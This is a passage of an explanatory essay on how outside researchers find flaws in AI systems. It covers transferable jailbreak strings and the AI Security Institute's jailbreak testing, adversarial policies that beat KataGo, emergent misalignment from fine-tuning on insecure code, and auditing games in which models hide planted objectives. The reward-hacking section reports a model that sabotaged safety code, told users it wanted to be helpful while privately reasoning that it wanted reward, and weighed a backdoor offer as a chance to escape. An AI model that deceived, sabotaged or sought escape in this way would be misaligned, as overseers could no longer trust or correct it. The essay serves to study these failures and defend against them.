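Many of the strings still drew forbidden answers from ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude, as well as from openly available models including Llama 2, Pythia and Falcon. Success rates reached 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on Google's PaLM-2, but only 2.1% on Claude. The researchers thought the OpenAI models might have been especially vulnerable because one of the small models had been trained on ChatGPT's output and so may have resembled it. Someone with no access to a company's weights could therefore develop an attack on a free model and use it on the company's product.

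The researchers told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before they published. A company could block the particular strings easily enough, but the search could produce more. Zou and colleagues were pessimistic about a general repair because of what had happened with image-recognition software. Researchers had known for years that tiny changes to a picture could make such software misidentify it, and the best defences were slow, made the software less accurate on normal pictures and usually stopped only a narrow class of attacks. As a result hardly anyone used them. (Developers of Go-playing programs have had similar trouble removing a known weakness.)

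Researchers have since proposed many defences for language models. Some seem to work against the attacks that existed when their inventors tested them, but a real attacker can study a defence and design an attack to beat it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger attacks, adapted to the defences they faced, got past defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections (malicious instructions planted in material that a model reads).

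Refusal failures are mainly evidence about misuse, because someone has to set out to cause them. They are also some evidence about misalignment, because developers use similar training to shape a model's general dispositions. Refusal training works well on familiar requests but can fail on unusual ones. Carlsmith worries that safe motives could fail in a similar way, though that failure wouldn't need an attacker.

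### Safeguards now take longer to break

The best figures on whether jailbreaking has become harder come from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models in partnership with leading AI companies. Its staff act as attackers and look for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that work across a wide range of malicious requests. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes the institute's first public overview, released in December 2025, as drawing on two years of testing.

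In that overview, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the AI Security Institute says it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The answers it obtained this way were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

However, the effort needed to break a system had risen sharply in some cases. The institute tested two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse, including weapons. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first with a publicly known method. Breaking the second required a new method and took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

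This compares only two systems, so it doesn't show a trend across the industry, and the gains are very uneven. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, describes a model that took about five hours to break on biological misuse but only about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. Recent models from different companies took from roughly 30 minutes to five hours to break. Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric", and it depends partly on the attackers' skill. In his experience, attackers have become more sophisticated whenever defences have improved, and he thinks developers are still a long way from stopping a determined adversary.

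The improvement came mostly from deliberate investment. Some companies added separate programs that check conversations for dangerous content, trained their models more thoroughly to resist attacks, and put more effort into finding and quickly blocking universal jailbreaks. Greater intelligence seems to have contributed little. In data from a public competition, models' scores on a standard test of scientific knowledge accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attack. Davies recalls that people once hoped smarter models would recognize jailbreaks and stop falling for them, but his team has not found this to be the main source of progress.

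This supports the optimists more than the history of memorised text does. Outside testers found attacks, companies worked with them on fixes, and at least one later system was much harder to break. Making an attack take hours instead of minutes will stop many casual attackers, even if the underlying weakness remains. But a skilled group with a strong motive could still spend a working day finding a jailbreak and then use it many times.

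### Why the same flaw matters more as models improve

In 2023, a chatbot whose refusal training failed might produce something offensive, or instructions that a reader could have found elsewhere. The harm a jailbreak can do depends on the model's knowledge and abilities, which have grown quickly.

The AI Security Institute's figures illustrate the change up to late 2025. The first model to beat human experts at troubleshooting biology and chemistry experiments appeared in mid-2024, and by the end of 2025 every leading model the institute tested could do so. In one study, people without scientific training tried to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. The odds of producing a workable plan were 4.7 times as high for those who used leading AI models as for those who used only the internet. In cybersecurity, the best models succeeded at fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks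 in late 2023 and about half two years later. In 2025 the institute also tested the first model that could complete any expert-level tasks.

A company's jailbreak rate could therefore stay the same from one model to the next while the danger grows. Pessimists can reasonably add that most of the patching so far happened when failures were low-stakes. If developers still have not fixed the weakness by the time a single jailbreak could contribute to a mass-casualty attack, outsiders may find the next jailbreak too late to prevent serious harm.

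The institute argues that strong safeguards on the most capable and widely used models can delay the point at which dangerous help becomes cheap and easy to get. They can only delay it because the cost of building a system with any given ability falls over time, so other developers will eventually be able to build dangerous systems with weak safeguards or none. Governments and companies could use the extra time to prepare, for example by strengthening regulation and making society more resilient. On this view, a patch can be worth having even if nobody ever fixes the underlying weakness.

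Developers who publish their models' weights are much less able to create such a delay. Anyone who downloads the model can cheaply remove its trained refusals and switch off the monitoring programs around it. The institute sees some promise in leaving dangerous material out of the training data so that a model never learns the harmful ability, but it is not yet clear how precisely or how well that works.

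## Superhuman Go programs: a weakness that survived its repairs

In 2022 outside researchers discovered how to lead KataGo, the strongest Go program anyone could download, into a blunder that amateurs easily avoid. Its developer tried to train the program to avoid the mistake, a more ambitious fix than OpenAI's filters on what ChatGPT users could type.

### How KataGo learns and chooses moves

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 lines by 19, and the player who controls more of the board wins. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group. A player captures an opposing group by occupying all its liberties, the empty points next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, or "eyes", is normally safe because the opponent cannot fill both at once.

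David Wu released KataGo in 2019. Its neural network suggests likely next moves from a position and estimates each side's chance of winning. Before each move, KataGo uses the network to search ahead through promising moves and the replies to them. Developers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines per move.

KataGo learns by playing huge numbers of games against itself, a method called self-play. Training adjusts the network so that its suggestions move closer to the moves the search ranked highest and its forecasts closer to the actual results. A better network improves the search, which gives the network better moves to learn from.

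### An opponent trained against a fixed copy

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues at universities and the nonprofit FAR.AI trained another program, the attacker, solely to beat KataGo. The attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo, which could not learn from its defeats. When the attacker searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This required only the ability to query the network.

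An attacker that loses every game learns very slowly, so the researchers first trained it against early, weak versions of KataGo. They moved to stronger versions as the attacker improved, and then let KataGo search further ahead.

The first successful attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This worked mainly when KataGo did little or no searching. The researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until it was safe, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 of its test games. They then trained a new attacker against this protected version, and it learned to capture large ring-shaped groups.

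The ring attacker won all 1,048 games when KataGo did not search. It won 97% of games at 4,096 visits, where the researchers estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. In tests of 50 games each, it won 82% at a million visits and 72% at ten million. Ten million visits can take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, so extra search was not a practical defence.

Human amateurs could beat the attacker. It had learned to exploit one weakness in KataGo, and its training used about 14% as much computing as KataGo's own.

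Other programs had the same weakness. The attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two superhuman programs it had never practiced against. Those rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs should win almost no games against such programs.

People could use the strategy too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the attacker's game records and then played without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose.

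### How KataGo loses the ring

The attacker starts by building a small group in an area where KataGo will surround it. KataGo's stones eventually form a ring around the group, and the attacker surrounds the ring. KataGo can usually still save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, but it plays elsewhere. The attacker then fills the ring's last liberties and captures it, which often decides the game.

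KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often collapsed only one move before KataGo lost the ring, when it was much too late to respond.

Wu offered an explanation in a forum thread, *Ars Technica article about go*. He thinks the network has learned to do something like walking along a group in every direction, counting liberties and eyes until it reaches the ends. A large ring has no ends, so the network would count the same liberties and eyes repeatedly and rate the group as much safer than it is. Wu called this an oversimplification, but it fits what Wang and colleagues found. When they compared a ring with an almost identical position, with one stone changed to break the ring, a few of the network's internal signals differed sharply.

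### Why years of expert play had not exposed it

Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo to practise and to analyse games for about three years, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness. Large rings are rare in ordinary games, and Wu estimates that the faulty way of counting works in more than 99.9% of natural positions. When a ring appears, it is often safe for other reasons. Strong players were also trying to play good Go, whereas the attacker set up the trap with moves that would normally be poor.

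Self-play did not help, because KataGo was practising against a copy of itself with the same weakness. Neither copy was likely to build a ring trap if neither could predict that it would work.

The mistake was already partly known. Wu had tested other programs a couple of years earlier and found that they misjudged rings badly. The new development was an automated opponent that could steer whole games toward these positions. Anyone who knew only that KataGo sometimes misjudged an unusual shape could easily have underestimated how much the flaw mattered.

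### Training on prepared positions

Wu quickly responded by having KataGo begin 0.08% of its self-play games, from mid-December 2022, in positions where the ring attack was already under way. He later added other ring positions that online players had found, raising the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker gradually stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it began to beat the new versions too.

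Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), including several of the same researchers, tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* Training on prepared positions had cut the original attacker's win rate to 0%. After being retrained with 8% of the computing used for the defence, the attacker was back up to a 92% win rate with only a slight variation on its old strategy.

Attackers won less often when KataGo searched further ahead, but still often enough to show that the weakness remained. The table gives results from both teams, with an attacker retrained for each later version of KataGo.

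| Version of KataGo | Attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate with more search |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the defence | 97% | 72% at 10 million visits |
| May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 visits |
| December 2023 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| May 2024 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits |

The figures after May 2023 show that about a year and a half of training on rings had not removed the problem. Their rise does not mean that KataGo was becoming easier to beat, because the attackers had different amounts and kinds of training.

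Tseng and colleagues also found a different weakness in the December 2023 version. In their "gift attack", KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then needs to take one back. It cannot do so because the rules forbid a move that would repeat an earlier position, so a group of the attacker's stones that should have died survives. The blunder is especially odd because KataGo's network receives information about which moves this rule forbids. The attacker won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, well above the roughly 64 at which this version becomes superhuman, but did much worse against deeper search.

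Wu added positions from the gift attack and the latest ring attack to KataGo's training in February 2024. By May, the gift attacker's win rate at 512 visits had fallen from 91% to zero, and the ring attacker's at 4,096 visits from 65% to 3%. The researchers then retrained an older ring attacker, which learned to build bigger rings and won the games in the table's last row. In the terms used for ChatGPT, Wu had patched each known attack without repairing KataGo's judgement of rings.

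Pelrine could still learn some of the new strategies. According to *Positional adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, he beat the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits on his third attempt with the bigger rings. He had needed more than 20 attempts to win with an earlier variation, at only 512 visits. He managed the gift attack only when KataGo was barely searching.

### Repeated rounds of attack and defence

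For their second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against an attacker, retrained the attacker to beat the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. Games against the attacker made up 18% of KataGo's training games, a far larger share than Wu had used. The researchers were willing to give up some ordinary playing strength, and the resulting program was slightly weaker than the original but still superhuman.

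With a moderate amount of search, the final version beat all the attackers it had trained against in the great majority of games, but it had not learned to handle rings in general. The last attacker, which it had never trained against, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. A new attacker from outside the nine rounds won 81% at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. The new rings differed in size, position and the shape of the group inside them. These differences hardly matter to a human, who can use the same defence against every ring.

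The researchers report that the last attacker used 26% as much computing as the defended program, and the fresh one less than 5%. These percentages understate the relative effort of attacking, because the defender's total includes the computing that first taught KataGo to play Go. Across the nine rounds, the defence took the equivalent of 282 days on one graphics chip, while finding the attacks took 5,114 days, about 18 times as much. Stopping an attack took little computing once the researchers had found it, but it was hard to find enough different attacks to teach KataGo the general lesson.

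### A different network design

KataGo used a convolutional network, which analyses the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Wu had suggested that this might explain the flaw, since the network could learn a local method of judging groups that fails on large ones. Tseng and colleagues tested the idea by training a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly.

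The new program was slower to train and weaker for the same amount of search, but it played at about the level of top professionals and won two of three games against professional players. But a retrained ring attacker beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits, and Pelrine also beat it with a ring. Even the original attacker, which had never trained against it, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a network that combines both designs. Tseng, McLean and colleagues describe this hybrid as more robust than a similarly sized convolutional network but still vulnerable. In the conference version of their own paper (2025), they name self-play as a likely remaining cause, because an opponent with the same strengths and habits may never expose a program's mistake.

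They did not test the larger and stronger networks that KataGo began releasing in May 2024, so their results don't show how vulnerable the newest versions are. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1, but the match is not much evidence about the ring weakness. According to Guancha's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, Shin started with a two-stone advantage and KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. In the deciding game Shin avoided heavy fighting and steadily secured territory.

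### What optimists and pessimists can take from Go

Optimists can point out that outsiders found a serious weakness in KataGo, a system that played Go far better than they did. They could train a program to look for its mistakes, so they did not need to become better players themselves. From the resulting games, people understood the trick well enough to use it themselves and to explain the defence to beginners. Wu cooperated throughout, and his changes stopped the attacks he knew about.

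The evidence on repair favours the pessimists. Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because they expected it to favour defence. Each turn allows only a limited set of moves, a win is easy to recognise, and playing well already means coping with an opponent who is trying to win. The defenders also knew what kind of mistake to look for. Three reasonable defences still failed, so developers should not assume that greater ability will remove strange weaknesses from systems with more complicated jobs.

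A repair may still be possible. Wu devoted only a tiny share of KataGo's training to rings, and the nine-round defence ended when the researchers ran out of computing budget. Tseng and colleagues suggest finding a wider range of attacks with less computing, or replacing ordinary self-play with training against a varied population of opponents. They did not test either approach.

The comparison with a dangerous AI system is also limited because anyone could download KataGo, so the attacker could practise against a fixed copy for as long as the researchers could pay for the computing. The original attacker made little progress for the equivalent of a few hundred days on one chip before abruptly finding a strategy that worked against deep search.

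Like the face classifiers, KataGo did not disguise its behavior, so the researchers could treat its blunders as real mistakes. Because losing a game of Go hurts nobody, Wu could leave a flawed program in public use while he worked on the next version.

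## Emergent misalignment: an alignment failure found by accident

The misalignment that pessimists mainly fear is different from wrong labels, leaked text and lost games of Go. In February 2025, outside researchers reported that a small amount of extra training on bad code had changed the general behavior of GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's strongest models. The altered model sometimes praised the Nazis or suggested murder. The researchers had not been looking for this effect, which they called emergent misalignment.

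### Training on insecure code

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of the experiment in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 ordinary programming requests, each answered with code that had a security hole the reply never mentioned. One program copied a file and then left it open for anyone on the computer to change. After training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks, as the researchers expected.

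The model also gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. When the researchers asked for its thoughts on AI and people, it answered that AI should enslave humans. It advised a bored user to try expired medicines and suggested a hitman to someone fed up with their husband.

To measure the effect, the team asked eight questions many times and had GPT-4o score the answers for harm. The altered model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and the original model never did. The team had chosen those eight questions because they drew interesting answers, which pushes the figure up. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was only 6% on 48 questions the team had fixed in advance.

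Stronger models did worse. The rate rose to about 50% in GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, while weaker models such as GPT-4o mini showed almost no effect. Owain Evans, who supervised the project and runs the nonprofit Truthful AI, partly explains this in the 2026 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. He says that giving a beginner dangerous code without a warning is a kind of deception, and that a weaker model may not understand the situation well enough to learn anything general from it.

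### What the controls showed

The researchers trained other copies of GPT-4o to find out which part of the data mattered. A copy trained on secure code stayed well behaved, so fine-tuning alone was not the cause. Another copy, trained to comply with harmful requests, did so but rarely gave hostile answers to innocent questions. The insecure-code model gave such answers more often but still refused most harmful requests. Emergent misalignment therefore differs from the jailbreaks that other researchers had found.

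In the most informative control, users asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a computer security class. The replies contained the same code as before, but the misalignment disappeared. Betley and colleagues concluded that the apparent intent behind the code mattered more than the code itself. An assistant is being helpful when it supplies flawed code for a class, but not when it slips that code to an unsuspecting beginner.

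*Conditional misalignment* (2026), by Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, later qualified this result. The team, which included some of the original researchers, trained GPT-4.1 on the classroom data and again found almost no misalignment with the standard questions. When they reworded the questions to mention a class and a legitimate purpose, the model gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time. A version trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with either wording. In GPT-4o, the model the first team tested, the rate was only 0.3%, so the original finding mostly stands for that model.

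Betley and colleagues also produced the effect with training data that contained no code. They told a model to be evil and had it continue thousands of number sequences, then trained GPT-4o on the numbers without the instruction. The sequences contained many numbers with negative associations, such as 666 and 911, but no harmful advice, so someone checking them for dangerous content could easily have approved them. The trained model gave misaligned answers mainly when the researchers formatted their questions like the training examples.

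### How the team came upon it

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that the researchers had originally trained the insecure-code models for a different project, on whether language models can describe behaviour they have learned. In that project, a model trained to prefer risky gambles described itself as "bold", although its training examples never used words like "risk". The team then asked the insecure-code model to rate the security of its code and its own alignment out of 100. It gave 15 for security and 40 for alignment.

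Jan Betley mentioned this to his wife, the computer scientist Anna Sztyber-Betley, who suggested asking the model for a napalm recipe. The model refused, but the hostile answers appeared when the researchers moved on to harmless questions. Betley called it "a totally accidental finding".

Other researchers had not expected the result either. Evans told 80,000 Hours that he knew of no theory that predicted it. His team also ran a small survey, describing the experiment without revealing the outcome, and the respondents did not expect the actual result.

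The discovery was only partly luck, because the team was already asking models unusual questions about themselves and took a strange answer seriously. Janus, a commentator quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Emergent Misalignment*, argued that noticing and following up such oddities should be a normal part of research on language models. Still, the researchers had trained the model for another purpose, and a team that tested only the model's coding would have missed the wider change in its behavior.

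The *Nature* paper counts as outside research because its contributors worked at nonprofits, universities and the UK's AI Security Institute, apart from one with no affiliation. The GPT-4o experiments required OpenAI's fine-tuning service, not just query access. OpenAI also gave the researchers free computing credits. A company that sold only a chatbot could have unintentionally prevented the whole experiment.

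OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, about nine months before the finding appeared. The released model did not behave this way, but a customer who fine-tuned it on bad data during those months could have made it misaligned by mistake.

### OpenAI looks inside the model

In June 2025, four months after the first report, OpenAI published a follow-up, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). The paper reproduced the effect and found that training on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance caused more misalignment than training on insecure code. The researchers also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a score for each attempt at a task. A score carries much less information than a written example, so they suspected that the model already had some internal representation of bad behaviour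 that was easy to strengthen.

They looked for it with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text. They compared about 2.1 million features before and after the bad training and picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most. They then artificially strengthened each one in the original GPT-4o to see whether the model became misaligned.

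The feature with the strongest effect responded to quotations from morally dubious characters, and the team named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the altered models behave better. Several other influential features responded to sarcasm or deliberately bad advice.

This suggests how narrow training can have such broad effects. A language model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its pretraining text, including villains. A villain is more likely than a helpful assistant to hand over sabotaged code, so training on such code strengthens the model's imitation of villains, including their other bad behaviour. In the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans (2025) adds that every fine-tuning example shows bad behaviour, so nothing in the training pushes the model to stay good elsewhere.

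Later work supports much of this account. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found related features in four models with published weights. Strengthening a single feature raised misalignment to as much as 62%. The researchers also searched a million web pages for text linked to those features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

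OpenAI's researchers also found that the misalignment was easy to reverse. Further training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced the misalignment rate to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. The health advice mostly stopped the bad behaviour from spreading to other subjects, but it was less effective against the insecure coding that had started the problem. The model trained on it remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

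The persona feature might also give early warning of misalignment. Its activity rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, even though the team's ordinary questions still revealed no misalignment at that level.

### Anthropic studies cheating during training

A sceptic could object that no sensible developer would train an assistant on thousands of examples of secretly sabotaged code. In a study released in November 2025, Anthropic tested a more likely route, reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in training by cheating instead of doing the task. For example, a model might make a program quit before the tests that would expose its mistakes. According to CyberScoop's *New research finds that Claude breaks bad if you teach it to cheat*, the study had 21 authors, including some from the nonprofit Redwood Research.

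The researchers told a model about ways to cheat, either in its instructions or through made-up documents added to its training text. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks where the cheats worked. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that these were real tasks from the development of Claude, Anthropic's assistant. As soon as the model learned to cheat, it did worse on all Anthropic's tests for misalignment.

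Some of this behaviour was more worrying than rude answers about humanity. Evans says that when Anthropic had the model work on a real safety research project, it tried to sabotage the code. When users asked about its goals, it sometimes reasoned privately that it wanted reward, then told them it wanted to be helpful. In another test, a hacking group offered to free the model if it planted a backdoor in a company's system. CyberScoop reports that the model declined, but in its written reasoning it treated the offer as a possible chance to escape its safety limits and weighed the risk of being caught.

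One remedy resembled the classroom control in the original experiment. Anthropic added a line to the training instructions saying that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated, but it mostly did not develop the wider misalignment. Researchers call this inoculation prompting, and Dubiński and colleagues note that Anthropic has used it in training its production models.

Outsiders could not repeat the study exactly, because they had neither Claude's weights nor the company's training tasks. Researchers at the AI Security Institute built their own version with four openly available models (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*). Most of the models learned to cheat, but the misalignment was patchy. In one run, a model framed a human colleague in 65% of trials of one test, but its average rate of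 misaligned behavior across all the tests was only 12.8%.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports clearer results with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Learning to cheat made the model broadly misaligned, and inoculation prompting prevented this. The researchers also tried to protect the model in advance by training it on about 56,000 made-up documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find weaknesses. The model then described cheating favourably, even when the researchers argued with it. But after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. A developer who relied on the model's stated views would have thought the protection had worked.

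### What researchers know in 2026

The effect is real but less general than the first headlines implied. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, then trained 12 openly available models on insecure code, twice each. Only two models, both very large, became misaligned both times. Other data can affect much smaller models, though. Betley and colleagues cite work in which training on bad medical, financial or sports advice produced misalignment rates of up to 40%.

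Researchers disagree about whether careful training can avoid the problem. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In five of the seven runs that showed the effect, stopping early prevented it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. The other two runs kept 75% and 87%. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore call emergent misalignment an avoidable result of overtraining.

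Betley and colleagues had looked at a different model and doubted that stopping early would help, because its misalignment kept growing along with its coding performance. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied how fast a model learned over the course of one narrow task and did not find a clearly better-behaved version that had learned the task equally well. Even where early stopping works, a developer has to test for misalignment during training, which few people would have thought to do before 2025.

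Some results also depend on details that should not matter. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples at first seemed to erase the misalignment almost immediately, but the effect depended on superficial features of the training text. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes an attempt to stop training from strengthening the features linked to misalignment. This worked at first, but the misalignment returned with longer training, possibly through other features.

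The most troubling results come from Dubiński and colleagues, who tested several remedies twice, first with the standard questions and then with an added cue from the bad training data, such as a request to format the answer like computer code.

| Attempted remedy | Model | Misaligned answers, standard questions | With a cue from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix 20% insecure code with 80% good conversations | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
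| Mix 20% poisonous fish recipes with 80% safe recipes for other dishes | GPT-4o | 0% | up to 8.7% on the three questions shown |
| Have users ask for the insecure code for a class | GPT-4.1 | near zero | 7.1% |
| Retrain afterwards on 10,000 good conversations | GPT-4o | near zero | 0.41% |

The model trained on fish recipes gave normal suggestions to someone bored on a road trip, but sometimes gave harmful ones to someone bored on a fishing trip. A safety tester would have little reason to ask about fishing.

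Inoculation prompting had a similar weakness. In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on false trivia answers it had produced itself, and it still gave misaligned replies 11.6% of the time when they repeated the inoculation prompt. The experiment was simpler than Anthropic's training, so it doesn't show that Claude has the same problem. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

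Of the remedies in the table, retraining comes closest to a repair, since even the cues brought out very little misalignment afterward. The others seem to be only partial fixes, and they may make the remaining misalignment harder to find.

### A useful warning, or a lucky one?

Optimists have a good case here. A small group of outsiders found a new way for AI training to go wrong, using a service that any customer could buy, and it didn't take a disaster to reveal the problem. The largest developers took the finding seriously. Within nine months of the first report, OpenAI had a plausible explanation and Anthropic had tested a remedy on its own training tasks. The process worked fairly well even though this flaw is much closer to what pessimists fear than a mislabelled photo is.

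The finding also helps explain problems in models that developers use internally. Companies keep "helpful-only" versions, which answer dangerous requests so that staff can measure what a model can do. Wang and colleagues found that OpenAI's helpful-only GPT-4o sometimes recommended suicide to users who had not raised the subject, and they think its training probably generalised in an unintended way. Evans says that Anthropic's helpful-only models also turned out to be somewhat misaligned, which nobody had intended, and that staff were using them to develop new systems.

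Pessimists can answer that the outsiders created the misaligned system themselves, by altering a copy that they controlled and could discard afterwards, rather than finding one in the world. Safe experiments ought to work this way, but the case therefore provides little evidence about whether outsiders would notice a dangerous disposition that arose during a developer's own training. The helpful-only models are a closer test, but outsiders normally have no access to them.

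The altered GPT-4o also showed its hostility openly. It rated its own alignment poorly and wrote that AI should rule the world. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was easy because they already knew about the behaviour, had questions that brought it out and could compare the model with its earlier version. Anthropic's cheating model revealed less of its misalignment in its answers, but often revealed it in its written reasoning. Evans thinks current models are not very good at keeping such thoughts out of their reasoning, though he is unsure how long that will last. A model that concealed its aims would be a much harder test.

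The role of chance is harder to judge. Evans ended his 2025 talk by asking whether researchers could learn to predict results like this instead of discovering them by accident. His group has since come across another while studying something else. It trained a model to use 19th-century names for birds, and the model began to answer as if it were living in the 19th century, with some of the period's views about women. The group seems to be unusually good at noticing such results, but it still can't explain why the bird names affect some models and not others.

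## Planted hidden goals: can outsiders find what a model conceals?

The model trained on insecure code was openly hostile, but pessimists worry more about models that conceal their aims. Past discoveries are a poor guide to how often outsiders would miss such a model, because nobody can count undiscovered flaws. Some researchers therefore plant a flaw in a model and ask other people to look for it. Because the researchers know what they planted, they can count misses as well as finds. If they include harmless models, they can also count false alarms.

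### A goal planted in Claude

The best-known test of this kind is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), an Anthropic study by Marks and colleagues. It starts from a real weakness in how assistants are trained. Developers often use a second program, called a reward model, to score the assistant's answers in place of human judges. If the reward model scores answers highly for odd reasons, the assistant may learn to get high scores instead of helping the user.

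Marks's team gave a version of Claude an exaggerated form of this aim. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the team taught it that reward models have 52 biases, all of them invented. These included favoring recipes with chocolate, whether or not it suits the dish, and favoring a nonstandard style of variable names in Python.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe the three stages of training and repeat them in simplified form on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The model first learned about biases in reward models from made-up documents, then practised answering in ways that exploited them. Finally, the researchers trained it not to admit what it was doing. Their copy would explain photosynthesis and then recommend documentaries, because reward models supposedly score answers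 with film recommendations higher. It also exploited biases it had never practised exploiting, so it had apparently learned a general aim and not just a list of habits.

### Four teams with different access

Four teams then investigated the altered Claude without knowing its objective. Three had its weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth, which could only query the model, tried hard but failed. Marks told VentureBeat that audits like these took teams a few days.

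Several methods could expose the objective. A language model can write either side of a conversation, and the researchers had trained the model to hide the objective only when writing the assistant's side. When they made it write the user's next message, it sometimes revealed the objective. This worked in only 1.2% of samples, according to the replication, but an auditor can take many samples. Having the model complete a third-person passage about the assistant worked in 11.4%.

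Researchers also examined the model's internals with sparse autoencoders, the tool OpenAI later used to find a "toxic persona" feature. Some features activated when the model was processing information about its objective, even when the question was innocuous.

Most academics who study the strongest commercial models have the same access as the team that failed. But only one team worked under that restriction, and it may have been less skilled or less lucky than the others. The exercise tested what people can find with a given kind of access. Because Anthropic organised it, the result doesn't show whether a company would grant that access to outsiders.

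The replication adds some evidence that query access is not enough. Automated questioning almost never got the Llama copy to reveal its objective, and the two methods that had worked on Claude also failed. One internal feature became active when the model exploited a bias, but it also responded to chemistry terms, and the researchers did not test whether an auditor could have inferred the hidden goal from it.

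Anthropic has since given the original puzzle to AI agents, as reported in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025). An agent that could chat with the model, use interpretability tools and search the training data solved it 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its first ideas. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability and searching the training data were key to success, which fits the result with human teams. The researchers had used this puzzle while developing the agent, so the figures may overstate its ability.

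### Fourteen hidden behaviours

A single planted goal could easily be unusual, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These included flattering every user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. The team trained all the models not to confess.

The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and submitted ten guesses per attempt. An attempt counted as a success if any of the ten was right.

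| What the auditor could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a tool that pushes the model's internal activity toward honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus summaries from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a helper that writes varied openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a helper that gets the model to write users' messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper that gets the model to continue plain text | 58.0% |

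The three best tools did not use the model's internals, which complicates the lesson of the four teams. An auditor without interpretability tools can do fairly well, but needs more control over the model's input text than a chat window provides. Tools that used the internals helped only with the models that were easiest to audit, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%.

The auditor sometimes did worse with more evidence. Models that the researchers had pushed toward honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the auditor wasted time investigating those faults. In another case, the hidden behaviour was cheating on impossible programming problems. The model's internal features pointed to programming competitions and the format of their test data, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

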